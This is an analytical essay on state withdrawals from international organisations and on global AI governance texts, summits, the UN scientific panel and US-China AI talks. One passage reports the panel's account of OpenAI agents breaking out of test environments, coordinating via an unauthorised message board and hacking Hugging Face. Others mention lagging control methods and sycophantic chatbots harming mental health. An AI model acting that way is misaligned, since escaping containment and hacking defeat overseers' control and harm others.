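To find out whether UNESCO's experience is typical, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled a list of exits from international organisations since 1914 for *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). They had to rely mainly on news archives because every organisation announces membership changes in its own way. They found 488 exits across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. The remaining 387, counted up to 2022, were voluntary withdrawals, or between three and four a year. The rate has not risen in recent years.

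An organisation counts as formal only if it rests on a treaty and has at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. UNESCO qualifies, but the AI summits and the Global Dialogue do not. The American order to leave 66 bodies also looks smaller under this definition. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations, and according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas the order covers only a handful of them. Most of the other non-UN bodies it covers are coalitions, funds and programmes.

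News archives probably miss some quiet departures from obscure organisations, especially early ones, so the list may overstate how contentious a typical exit is. The list dates the first American exit from UNESCO to 1983, the year the United States gave notice, because other members can start to react then.

The data support the two political scientists' view that withdrawal is a bargaining tactic. Governments leave when they are dissatisfied, when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, and when their power is declining, since a declining state expects to have less leverage later. Nationalist and populist governments are not consistently more likely to leave.

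By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw, but a threat can work without an exit. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail. It complained that the rates subsidised parcels from China. The other members agreed in 2019 to let it set its own rates, and it withdrew the notice. The demand was narrow, other countries needed their mail delivered in America, and the waiting period set a deadline. None of these conditions applied to the US dispute with UNESCO over Palestine's membership.

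An actual exit rarely leads to deep reform by itself. The 2026 brief says that about half of leavers return, while a 2024 article by the same two political scientists gives 40%. The samples may differ, and both figures will look too low if recent leavers return later. As with UNESCO, a state may return after the organization reforms, after its own government changes, or after it discovers that it had overestimated what it could get by leaving.

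### States choose when to leave

These averages have the same selection problem as comparisons between the forums a state attends and those it skips. Governments are least likely to quit an organisation they depend on, so if those that leave suffer little, it may be because they chose organisations they could leave without much harm.

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) gives this as one reason why material losses should be small, and adds that a state may find a substitute or gain from leaving. The paper tests the idea on economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total and are easier to compare, and finds that withdrawing states suffered limited material consequences on average. That average does not show that a state could leave any organisation with little loss. The United States has quit UNESCO repeatedly but has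 stayed in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

The same problem affects the evidence on reform. An organisation in trouble is likely both to lose members and to change its management, so new management may follow an exit without being caused by it. UNESCO under M'Bow is an example, since many governments that stayed also wanted him gone.

### The cost in trust

The damage to a departing state's reputation is easier to detect than the damage to its trade. The 2025 chapter links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win an elected seat on the Security Council, and other countries become less likely to sign treaties with them. Some of this may reflect the turmoil that led to the exit, because investors worry about an erratic government whether or not it leaves an organisation.

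The United States and China are partly protected. Both have permanent seats on the Security Council, so they never stand for election to it, and few investors can afford to avoid either market.

In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt better separates the effects of leaving a treaty from the effects of whatever caused the exit. He used UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, which states ratified 74,255 times and left unilaterally only 572 times. Because one exit can prompt others, he studied the 222 that came first. He then compared how often members and non-members of the abandoned treaty ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left.

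After a country withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while non-members did not react in the same way. The usual idea of reputation does not easily explain this difference, since a withdrawal is public and every country can draw the same lesson from it. Schmidt argues that members feel personally let down and have to defend the treaty in public, which further damages relations. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention. Only exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects.

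Comparing the two groups rules out causes that affect all countries equally, such as a new government that dislikes treaties in general. It is less able to rule out a quarrel between the leaver and its fellow members, which could both cause the exit and reduce later agreements. An average loss of 7.9% is modest for a state that others badly want to deal with.

Schmidt's result implies that the United States should face less resentment for skipping the Global Dialogue than for leaving UNESCO, even if it loses as much influence in both cases. The members' resentment comes from a broken commitment, and a state that never joined has not broken one.

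### Organisations after a powerful member leaves

Other members may also follow a powerful state that leaves, though most exits prompt no others. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas caution that such clusters can also arise because several governments share a complaint.

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, with data later extended to 2020. An organisation counts as dead if it falls below three members, dissolves its secretariat or holds no full meeting for ten years. The paper uses a survival model to estimate how a withdrawal in one year changes an organisation's risk of death in the next, allowing for factors such as its region, purpose and size.

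An average exit made no clear difference to an organization's survival. A founding member's departure raised the risk of the organization ending about fivefold, which the article attributes to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. But an economically powerful member's departure was associated with survival. The proposed explanation is that such an exit can trigger reform or leave members who agree more with one another.

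The result for powerful states is weaker than it sounds. The estimated coefficient is about −37, which implies a risk of practically zero. A coefficient that extreme normally means no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. But only about 0.7% of organisations die each year, so we would expect fewer than one death among the roughly 100 exits by powerful states even if the exits had no effect. The estimate for founders probably rests on two or three deaths. The article reports mostly similar results over longer periods, and it is safe to conclude that organisations usually survive, but it is much less certain that powerful states help them by leaving. The United States is both a founder and a powerful member of UNESCO, so the two findings imply opposite effects when it leaves.

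Survival is also a low standard, since an organisation can meet for years without achieving much. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) instead examines whether cooperation continues. He collected 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States abandoned an institution, including treaties and funding cuts as well as formal exits. His statistical analysis supports two main explanations for why cooperation continues in some cases. Other powerful members may take over the leadership, or the institution may have enough staff, precise rules and legitimacy of its own to carry on.

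He also expects institutions to cope less well when the United States controls something they need to solve the problem, such as nuclear weapons or a large share of the world's emissions. Advanced AI models would clearly belong on that list. UNESCO mostly needed money, which others could replace, although he notes that it suffered a severe financial crisis first.

By 2025, UNESCO was better prepared for an American withdrawal. Azoulay called the third exit regrettable but "anticipated", according to Brookings. She put the American share at 8% of UNESCO's total budget, which includes voluntary donations. UNESCO clearly depends on American money much less than it did in 1984, when the United States paid 25% of the regular budget, although the two percentages are not directly comparable. An American threat to leave therefore carries less weight there than it did in 1983.

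## AI texts adopted with and without the United States

UNESCO's members wrote their AI Recommendation while the United States was only an observer, and its absence had almost no visible effect on the text. Governments have since agreed on other AI texts. The United States led the first, accepted some later ones and refused the rest. Comparing them gives some idea of whether the wording changes when the United States stays out, although the hosts, sponsors and voting rules also differed.

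The table lists seven texts in date order. None of them is binding.

| Text | American position | Safety | Military uses | Role of the UN | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Led the drafting | Test systems before release; stop using those that cannot comply with human rights law | Excluded | Its agencies help governments | Safety and access |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored a Chinese draft | Very little | Excluded | Its agencies help build skills | Access |
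| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | AI should be safe and trustworthy; no specific duties | Not covered | To host a planned panel and dialogue | Access, jobs, energy use |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Let it pass | Experts assess risks; no duties | Excluded | Runs the panel and the dialogue | Development and risk |
| A Coruña summit text, February 2026 | Refused to sign | Human responsibility, risk assessments, testing | The whole subject | No new role | Safety |
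| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Voluntary measures led by industry | Not covered | No new role | Access and growth |
| Second Committee draft, November 2026 | Voted no | Respect for human rights | Excluded | Brings states together to discuss AI | Access |

### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the drafting of the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. Governments agreed to promote testing before release, ways for outsiders to report flaws, and labels on AI-generated content. They also called on one another "to refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

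Much of the same resolution was about access. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that the Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divides between and within countries and that more than 120 states backed the text. China co-sponsored it, according to the Morning Star, a British newspaper. Developing countries have most of the votes in the Assembly, so the United States had to include their concerns in its draft to get a consensus.

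On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote a second AI resolution, drafted by China and co-sponsored by the United States. It called for help with training, infrastructure and research in developing countries, and contained very little about dangerous systems. The UN already showed a preference for access over safety when the United States was taking full part, so American absence cannot have created it.

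### Paris and New Delhi

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as meetings about safety. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such warning. About sixty signatories, including China and India, agreed that AI should be safe and trustworthy, but gave more space to digital divides, jobs, market concentration and data centres' energy use. They also repeated an earlier promise to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI at the UN.

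The United States and Britain did not sign the summit statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Britain's complaint suggests that the American refusal did not free the other countries to write a stricter text.

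France's priorities as host better explain the content. The French government wanted to attract investment and promote the country's AI companies, and it chose the summit's themes in 2024. Most of the agenda had been fixed for months when the Trump administration took over in January 2025, three weeks before the summit.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. On the morning of 20 February 2026, AFP reported Kratsios's rejection of global governance. The declaration came out the next day with more than eighty signatories, including Britain and China. It called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, but its safety measures were all voluntary and mostly led by industry. Kratsios could sign it without contradicting himself because it set no binding rules.

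The two summits make a fairly good comparison, because they had the same format and the United States refused to sign one text but signed the other. The text it signed was no stricter on safety, and probably a little weaker. The wording on voluntary measures may have been a concession to the United States. But India was also wary of early regulation, and it had organised the summit around what AI could do for developing countries. If the United States had refused to sign, the declaration would probably have lacked a prominent signature, but its text would have changed very little.

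### Fewer signatures on military AI

A separate series of summits deals with military AI. At The Hague in 2023, about sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about the same number backed a more detailed text, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China declined.

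The A Coruña text has twenty principles. Under them, humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and armed forces should keep clear chains of command, assess risks, test their systems and train the people who operate them. Governments should tell one another how they oversee such systems, where national security allows. These principles are far more concrete than anything in the New Delhi declaration, but they do not clearly go beyond what governments had endorsed in Seoul.

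Under the seven-state model, a stricter text should have become possible once the most reluctant states had left. Instead, the number of signatories fell by more than a third. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments wanted limits but did not want to bind themselves while their adversaries stayed free. The same reasoning underlies defensive weakening, but here the hesitant governments withheld their signatures rather than weakening the text. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies may also have made some of them cautious. China's refusal in Seoul was not a response to the American refusal, which came later.

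The United States also changed its position on military AI at the UN. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. A year later it voted against a similar one, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American delegates said the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a centrally controlled global regime. The resolution passed despite American opposition, as did another on the dangers of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

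### Resolution 79/325 and its drafts

Governments had agreed in September 2024 to create the UN panel and dialogue, as part of a broader text called the Global Digital Compact. They did not settle the terms until August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

The exclusion of military AI became broader during the talks on the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The second revision used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the earlier compact. In the third draft published by the United Nations, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. The fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue would do.

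The drafts do not record who asked for this limit. The United States had reason to ask for it, but so did Russia, China and every other country with a military AI programme. The limit is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because an army and a bank may use the same model. A panel that studies how such a model escapes control will learn things that matter to both the army and the bank.

The final version of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of forty experts who write an annual report summarising existing research. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The text also created a dialogue between governments. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can require anything of states or companies.

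The United Nations' official account of the meeting that adopted the resolution, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records that the Group of 77 and China said they had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. The European Union was pleased with the consensus. The United States let the text pass, though it was evidently willing to object alone. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1.

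These limits fit the model's account of consensus, in which the most reluctant participant determines how much the group can agree to. Even if the United States had walked out in the spring of 2025, the limits might not have loosened much, because Russia and China would still have been there. Neither wanted a UN body examining its military programmes or telling it what to do about its AI companies.

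### A vote against forty experts

Six months later, in February 2026, the United States did demand a vote on appointing the panel's forty experts. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

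The objection came too late to affect the mandate, since the Assembly was voting only on names. Other governments used the same meeting to try to influence how the panel would work. Britain asked the experts to publish their procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. China urged them to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a "core issue". Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian state institutions.

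The panel then gave safety more attention than China's request would suggest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its first report, published in July 2026. The experts found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

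### Geneva puts capacity first

The UN held the dialogue's first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States, which had boycotted the launch ten months earlier, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Commission sent a director-general, who asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

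Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the same concern came up in September, when the Assembly's president summed up the leaders' speeches and said AI governance must be "attentive to the needs of developing countries".

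Many of these governments have had little say in AI rules until now. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Most also have no frontier developer to regulate, so they ask first for computing power and training.

Given the ranking, a stronger American delegation probably would not have moved the Geneva discussion towards safety. Strickland's message about adoption and growth was closer to what the developing countries wanted than to what the safety groups did. A minister with the same instructions would have strengthened the push for access, though with American products in mind. The Biden administration might have pushed harder for safety, but that difference would have come from government policy rather than attendance.

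Participants in a closed discussion later that month disagreed about how much the Geneva meeting had achieved. Several saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found its discussions abstract. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so its supporters will need a new decision to continue it after that.

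### Strict proposals without a text

The Security Council heard much stricter proposals on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

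France had called the meeting as a briefing, and the Council adopted no text, although both frontier AI states were present.

Finland and Norway have called for control of frontier models that would start without the United States and China. This is the closest AI parallel to the Ottawa process on landmines, in which willing governments went ahead on their own. But the landmine ban had most of its effect inside the countries that joined. According to the UN panel's report, about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, about 15% is in China, and 10% is in all other countries combined.

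The American figure happens to match the leading state's share in the seven-state model, where the other six could reach an effect of 2 on their own. If China also stays out, coverage drops to 10% and the same text has an effect of only 0.8. Computing power is a rough measure of risk, and a small group's rule might attract others later. Until others join, a strict rule in the Nordic countries would leave nearly all frontier development unaffected.

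### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian media reported 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

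The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and supports the scientific panel and the dialogue. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies and that developing countries should have wider access. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

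One of its thirteen paragraphs states that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. That sentence is almost identical to one in the American-led resolution of March 2024, but this time the United States voted against the text. A state that drafts the first resolution on a subject can evidently influence later ones it opposes, because delegates like to reuse language that has already won consensus.

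Most of the opponents did not object to a UN role in AI. The European Union voted no even though it supports the panel and the dialogue. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches over others. Many governments also had an obvious reason to distrust a Russian initiative, whatever its wording.

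Other votes support this reading. In November 2025, only the United States and Argentina voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on information technology and development. On the day of the AI vote in 2026, the Second Committee approved a text on trade by 134 to 3, with Israel joining the United States and Argentina in opposition. The United States is normally almost alone in that committee, but 56 other states joined it in voting against the Russian draft. Their opposition is better evidence of Russia's standing than of agreement with American AI policy.

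### Stricter, vaguer or more about access?

None of the texts that the United States refused is clearly stricter on civilian AI than the 2024 resolution it led. That resolution calls on governments to stop using certain systems altogether. The Paris statement does not, and neither does the New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed. The only refused text with a detailed list of safety duties is from the A Coruña summit, but that summit was entirely about military AI, and the texts in its series had been getting more detailed since 2023, when the United States still supported the series.

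Vagueness is just as common when the United States takes part. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies including the United States, met at Évian in June 2026. Its members had just updated the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting framework through which companies describe how they manage AI risks, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts left it out. The leaders did agree to promote safety by design and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child abuse. Evidently, seven governments that share a narrow concern can be more specific than 193, even when one of them rejects global governance.

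The texts have moved towards access since Bletchley, and the United States has stepped back over the same period. Its withdrawal does not appear to have started the shift, since China's resolution and France's choice of themes both came before the change of government in Washington. At most, American absence could have removed a possible counterweight, and only if the absent government had wanted safety rules, which this one did not.

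Texts that passed by consensus in 2024 and 2025 now go to a recorded vote, partly because the United States asks for one. A divided vote weakens a resolution that has no legal force, since its influence depends on how many governments accept it. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the panel had been put to a vote. The United States therefore reduces the authority of these texts somewhat, even though their wording stays the same.

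### What Washington loses

A delegation with allies can still change the result of a close vote. The Russian draft would have failed if 22 of the 47 abstaining states had voted no, because a tied proposal is rejected. Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second dialogue. A government that offered to pay for their delegates might have won over some of the abstaining states cheaply. The United States was in a weak position to make that offer because it had called the dialogue an overreach.

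The scientific panel is another example of lost American influence. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described in September 2026 how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. American experts sit on the panel in a personal capacity, but their government, unlike Britain's, has no standing as a supporter when it wants to argue about the panel's methods. Other governments may end up using the panel's account of an American company's failure.

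China has been more active on technical questions. At the International Telecommunication Union's AI summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks for AI models, and invited organisations worldwide to join. The ITU also has a new group on AI agents. Such groups tend to start with definitions and test methods that later standards adopt, so a government that sends few experts at the start has less influence over those standards. AI agents are largely an American product, so the early definitions will matter to American companies.

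This loss is only partial. Michael Waltz told the Senate that the United States would engage with the ITU, among other bodies, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, its secretary-general at the July summit, is American. She helped launch a commission of about 44 members that includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Qualcomm and Anthropic, as well as the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. The companies' interests differ from the government's, but the companies are unlikely to let through a definition that would shut American AI agents out of foreign markets.

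China's larger ambitions are also still mostly proposals. In its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026, it called for AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, as Mills describes. It has also founded its own AI organisation. Since the United States stepped back, the adopted texts have moved towards access, which China wants. But most developing countries wanted that anyway, so the shift does not by itself show that Beijing is setting the UN's agenda.

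### No American developer has had to change anything

No text in the table has forced an American company to delay, alter or withdraw a model. The rules that American developers must consider come from governments acting alone. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The European Union's transparency rules took effect in August, although the EU had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

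The United States can reasonably conclude that it has lost little so far by staying out. It kept its freedom to act, and the other states adopted no rule that threatened its companies. But this is weak evidence about the effect of absence, because the texts the United States joined were no more demanding. For example, the resolution it led in 2024 has not constrained any American developer.

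## Arrangements built outside the common forums

The common forums have not burdened American developers so far, but they can't provide everything Washington wants from other governments. Washington wants friendly suppliers of chips and rare earths, for example, and early warning if a Chinese model does something dangerous. Since December 2025 it has pursued both through arrangements it designed itself. China has meanwhile founded an AI organisation without the United States.

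A state that builds its own forum can choose the members, subjects and procedure before others join, leaving out governments that would object and topics it dislikes. Other governments can then only accept or decline. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, since a country may join because its neighbours have, even if it would have preferred one forum for all. A rival can also build a forum and attract governments that the absent state has disappointed by offering them what they had asked for in the common forum.

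| Arrangement | Begun | Members | Form | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | 2 | Parallel statements by the two governments | Discuss AI's risks and benefits; warn of incidents |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 24 signatories | Non-binding declaration | Secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths |
| Statement on AI opportunity | June 2026 | 35 signatories | Joint statement | Pro-growth AI policy |
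| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | 29 signatories | Agreement to found an organisation | Cooperation on innovation; wider access to AI |

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited China in the spring of 2026, according to *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026) by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In early September, Chen reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that these would be the two governments' first official talks in Trump's second term to deal only with AI, and that the US Treasury would lead the American side.

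US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, which Beijing wanted loosened (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI and said it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

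Trump seemed less interested than his Treasury secretary. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he wrote of AI policy that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Xi's statement beside Trump a few hours later that AI must always remain under human control.

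The United States and China each published a version of the results at the end of the summit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews, quotes both. Both governments said they had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing used "artificial intelligence". Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

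Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit either country to slowing its AI development. China's published summary mentioned neither testing nor human oversight, so both topics may have been only American hopes for the agenda.

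### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Pacific economies, and discussed AI. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel, and nor do Bessent's reported remarks after the trip. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met quietly.

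The meeting produced one new commitment, at least on the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first said humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version would seem to forbid the guns on some warships that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

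The Chinese account quotes Xi only as saying that both countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He may have meant the same thing as Bessent, but Beijing did not present it as a military agreement. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In February 2026 both countries refused to sign the A Coruña text, which also keeps humans responsible for weapons that use AI. If Bessent's account is accurate, they have since agreed with each other to part of what they would not sign alongside 35 other governments. In that case, they probably objected less to that principle than to the rest of the text, or to having so many governments hold them to it. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects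 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Incidents without a definition

By mid-November neither government had said publicly which incidents the channel would cover, who would operate it, or what a government should do when it received an alert. Bessent spoke of swift notice but gave no deadline for sending or answering a warning, and no opening date for the channel.

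If the threshold for a warning is low, routine software failures will bury the serious warnings, but if it is high, a government may spend days deciding whether an incident qualifies. Each government also has reasons to keep quiet, because warning its main rival means disclosing that one of its companies has lost control of something, and perhaps how. Washington can only pass on what American companies have told it.

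In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, according to EconoTimes. He warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 2026 statements look much less detailed than the hotline agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1963, which specified the telegraph route, the equipment at each end and each government's duty to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened about ten weeks later. The two governments didn't agree on which nuclear accidents they had to report to each other until 1971, so a channel can be useful before its users have defined what to report.

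A hotline also works only if someone answers it. A China-US Focus essay on the 2024 talks expresses doubt about the value of an AI hotline because earlier China-US crisis channels worked badly. In February 2023, for instance, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes regular exchanges when there is no emergency, so that the operators know one another before they need to. It would limit the channel to shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by private groups. Attacks that one government blames on the other would go through other channels. This separation is sensible, but nobody may know in the first few hours whether an AI agent inside a power company's network has malfunctioned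 or is following orders.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. At its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

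The practical work so far concerns shipping. In July the State Department invited bids for a system that would certify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. Tanner and colleagues report that the department expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, using money Congress originally provided under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry. Records of where chips go could one day help governments check compliance with a limit on computing power, but the department designed the system to move goods faster.

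The same summit produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States signed with 34 other countries. Jacob Helberg, who presented it, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. IANS reported that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the summit that more than twenty countries supported the initiative, so others may have signed after he spoke. Neither Helberg's presentation nor the summary by Tanner and colleagues mentions any commitment on testing, incidents or dangerous capabilities. Pax Silica concerns the security of supplies from trusted countries, not the safety of models.

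The forum Washington founded does not replace the UN for the countries that joined. Germany and the Netherlands can sell chipmaking equipment to American partners and still support the UN's scientific panel. Joining one forum rarely obliges a government to leave another, which limits how far Washington can weaken the UN's work by founding alternatives.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

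Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Pacific economies, where Trump skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on the sidelines of the 2026 Shanghai conference, and the organisation will tentatively be based in Shanghai.

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Roytburg says its appeal to developing countries is that China will share AI with them instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members who hold that view would probably use the organisation to ask for chips, open models and training before they asked for limits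 on developers.

No major Western democracy signed. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner countries, mainly from the developing world, which matches the total of 29 if China is included. Even if all 28 belong to the Group of 77, WAICO has attracted only about a fifth of that group's 134 members. Far more governments voted for the Russian draft at the UN in November, but voting for a resolution requires much less of a government than joining an organisation.

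Officials publicized the number of signatories more than the rules for voting and funding, which will largely determine how much influence China has. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the others could outvote China, though governments that expect Chinese equipment and training may not want to. If votes depend on contributions, China will probably have the most votes.

China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade before WAICO. The bank's charter gave China about 26% of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 75%. The Obama administration discouraged allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea were among the 57 founding members. They wanted contracts for their companies and a say in how the bank would lend its $100 billion of capital. WAICO has no comparable attraction for rich countries, many of which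 already have access to American models and chips.

### What the bilateral deal buys

The argument for dealing with China alone is strong in theory. The two countries host about 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. In the seven-state model's rough measure, a level 1 rule that bound only them would have an effect of 0.9, slightly more than a level 8 rule adopted by every other country. Two governments can also agree more quickly than 193, and neither has to worry that the UN will build on its concessions.

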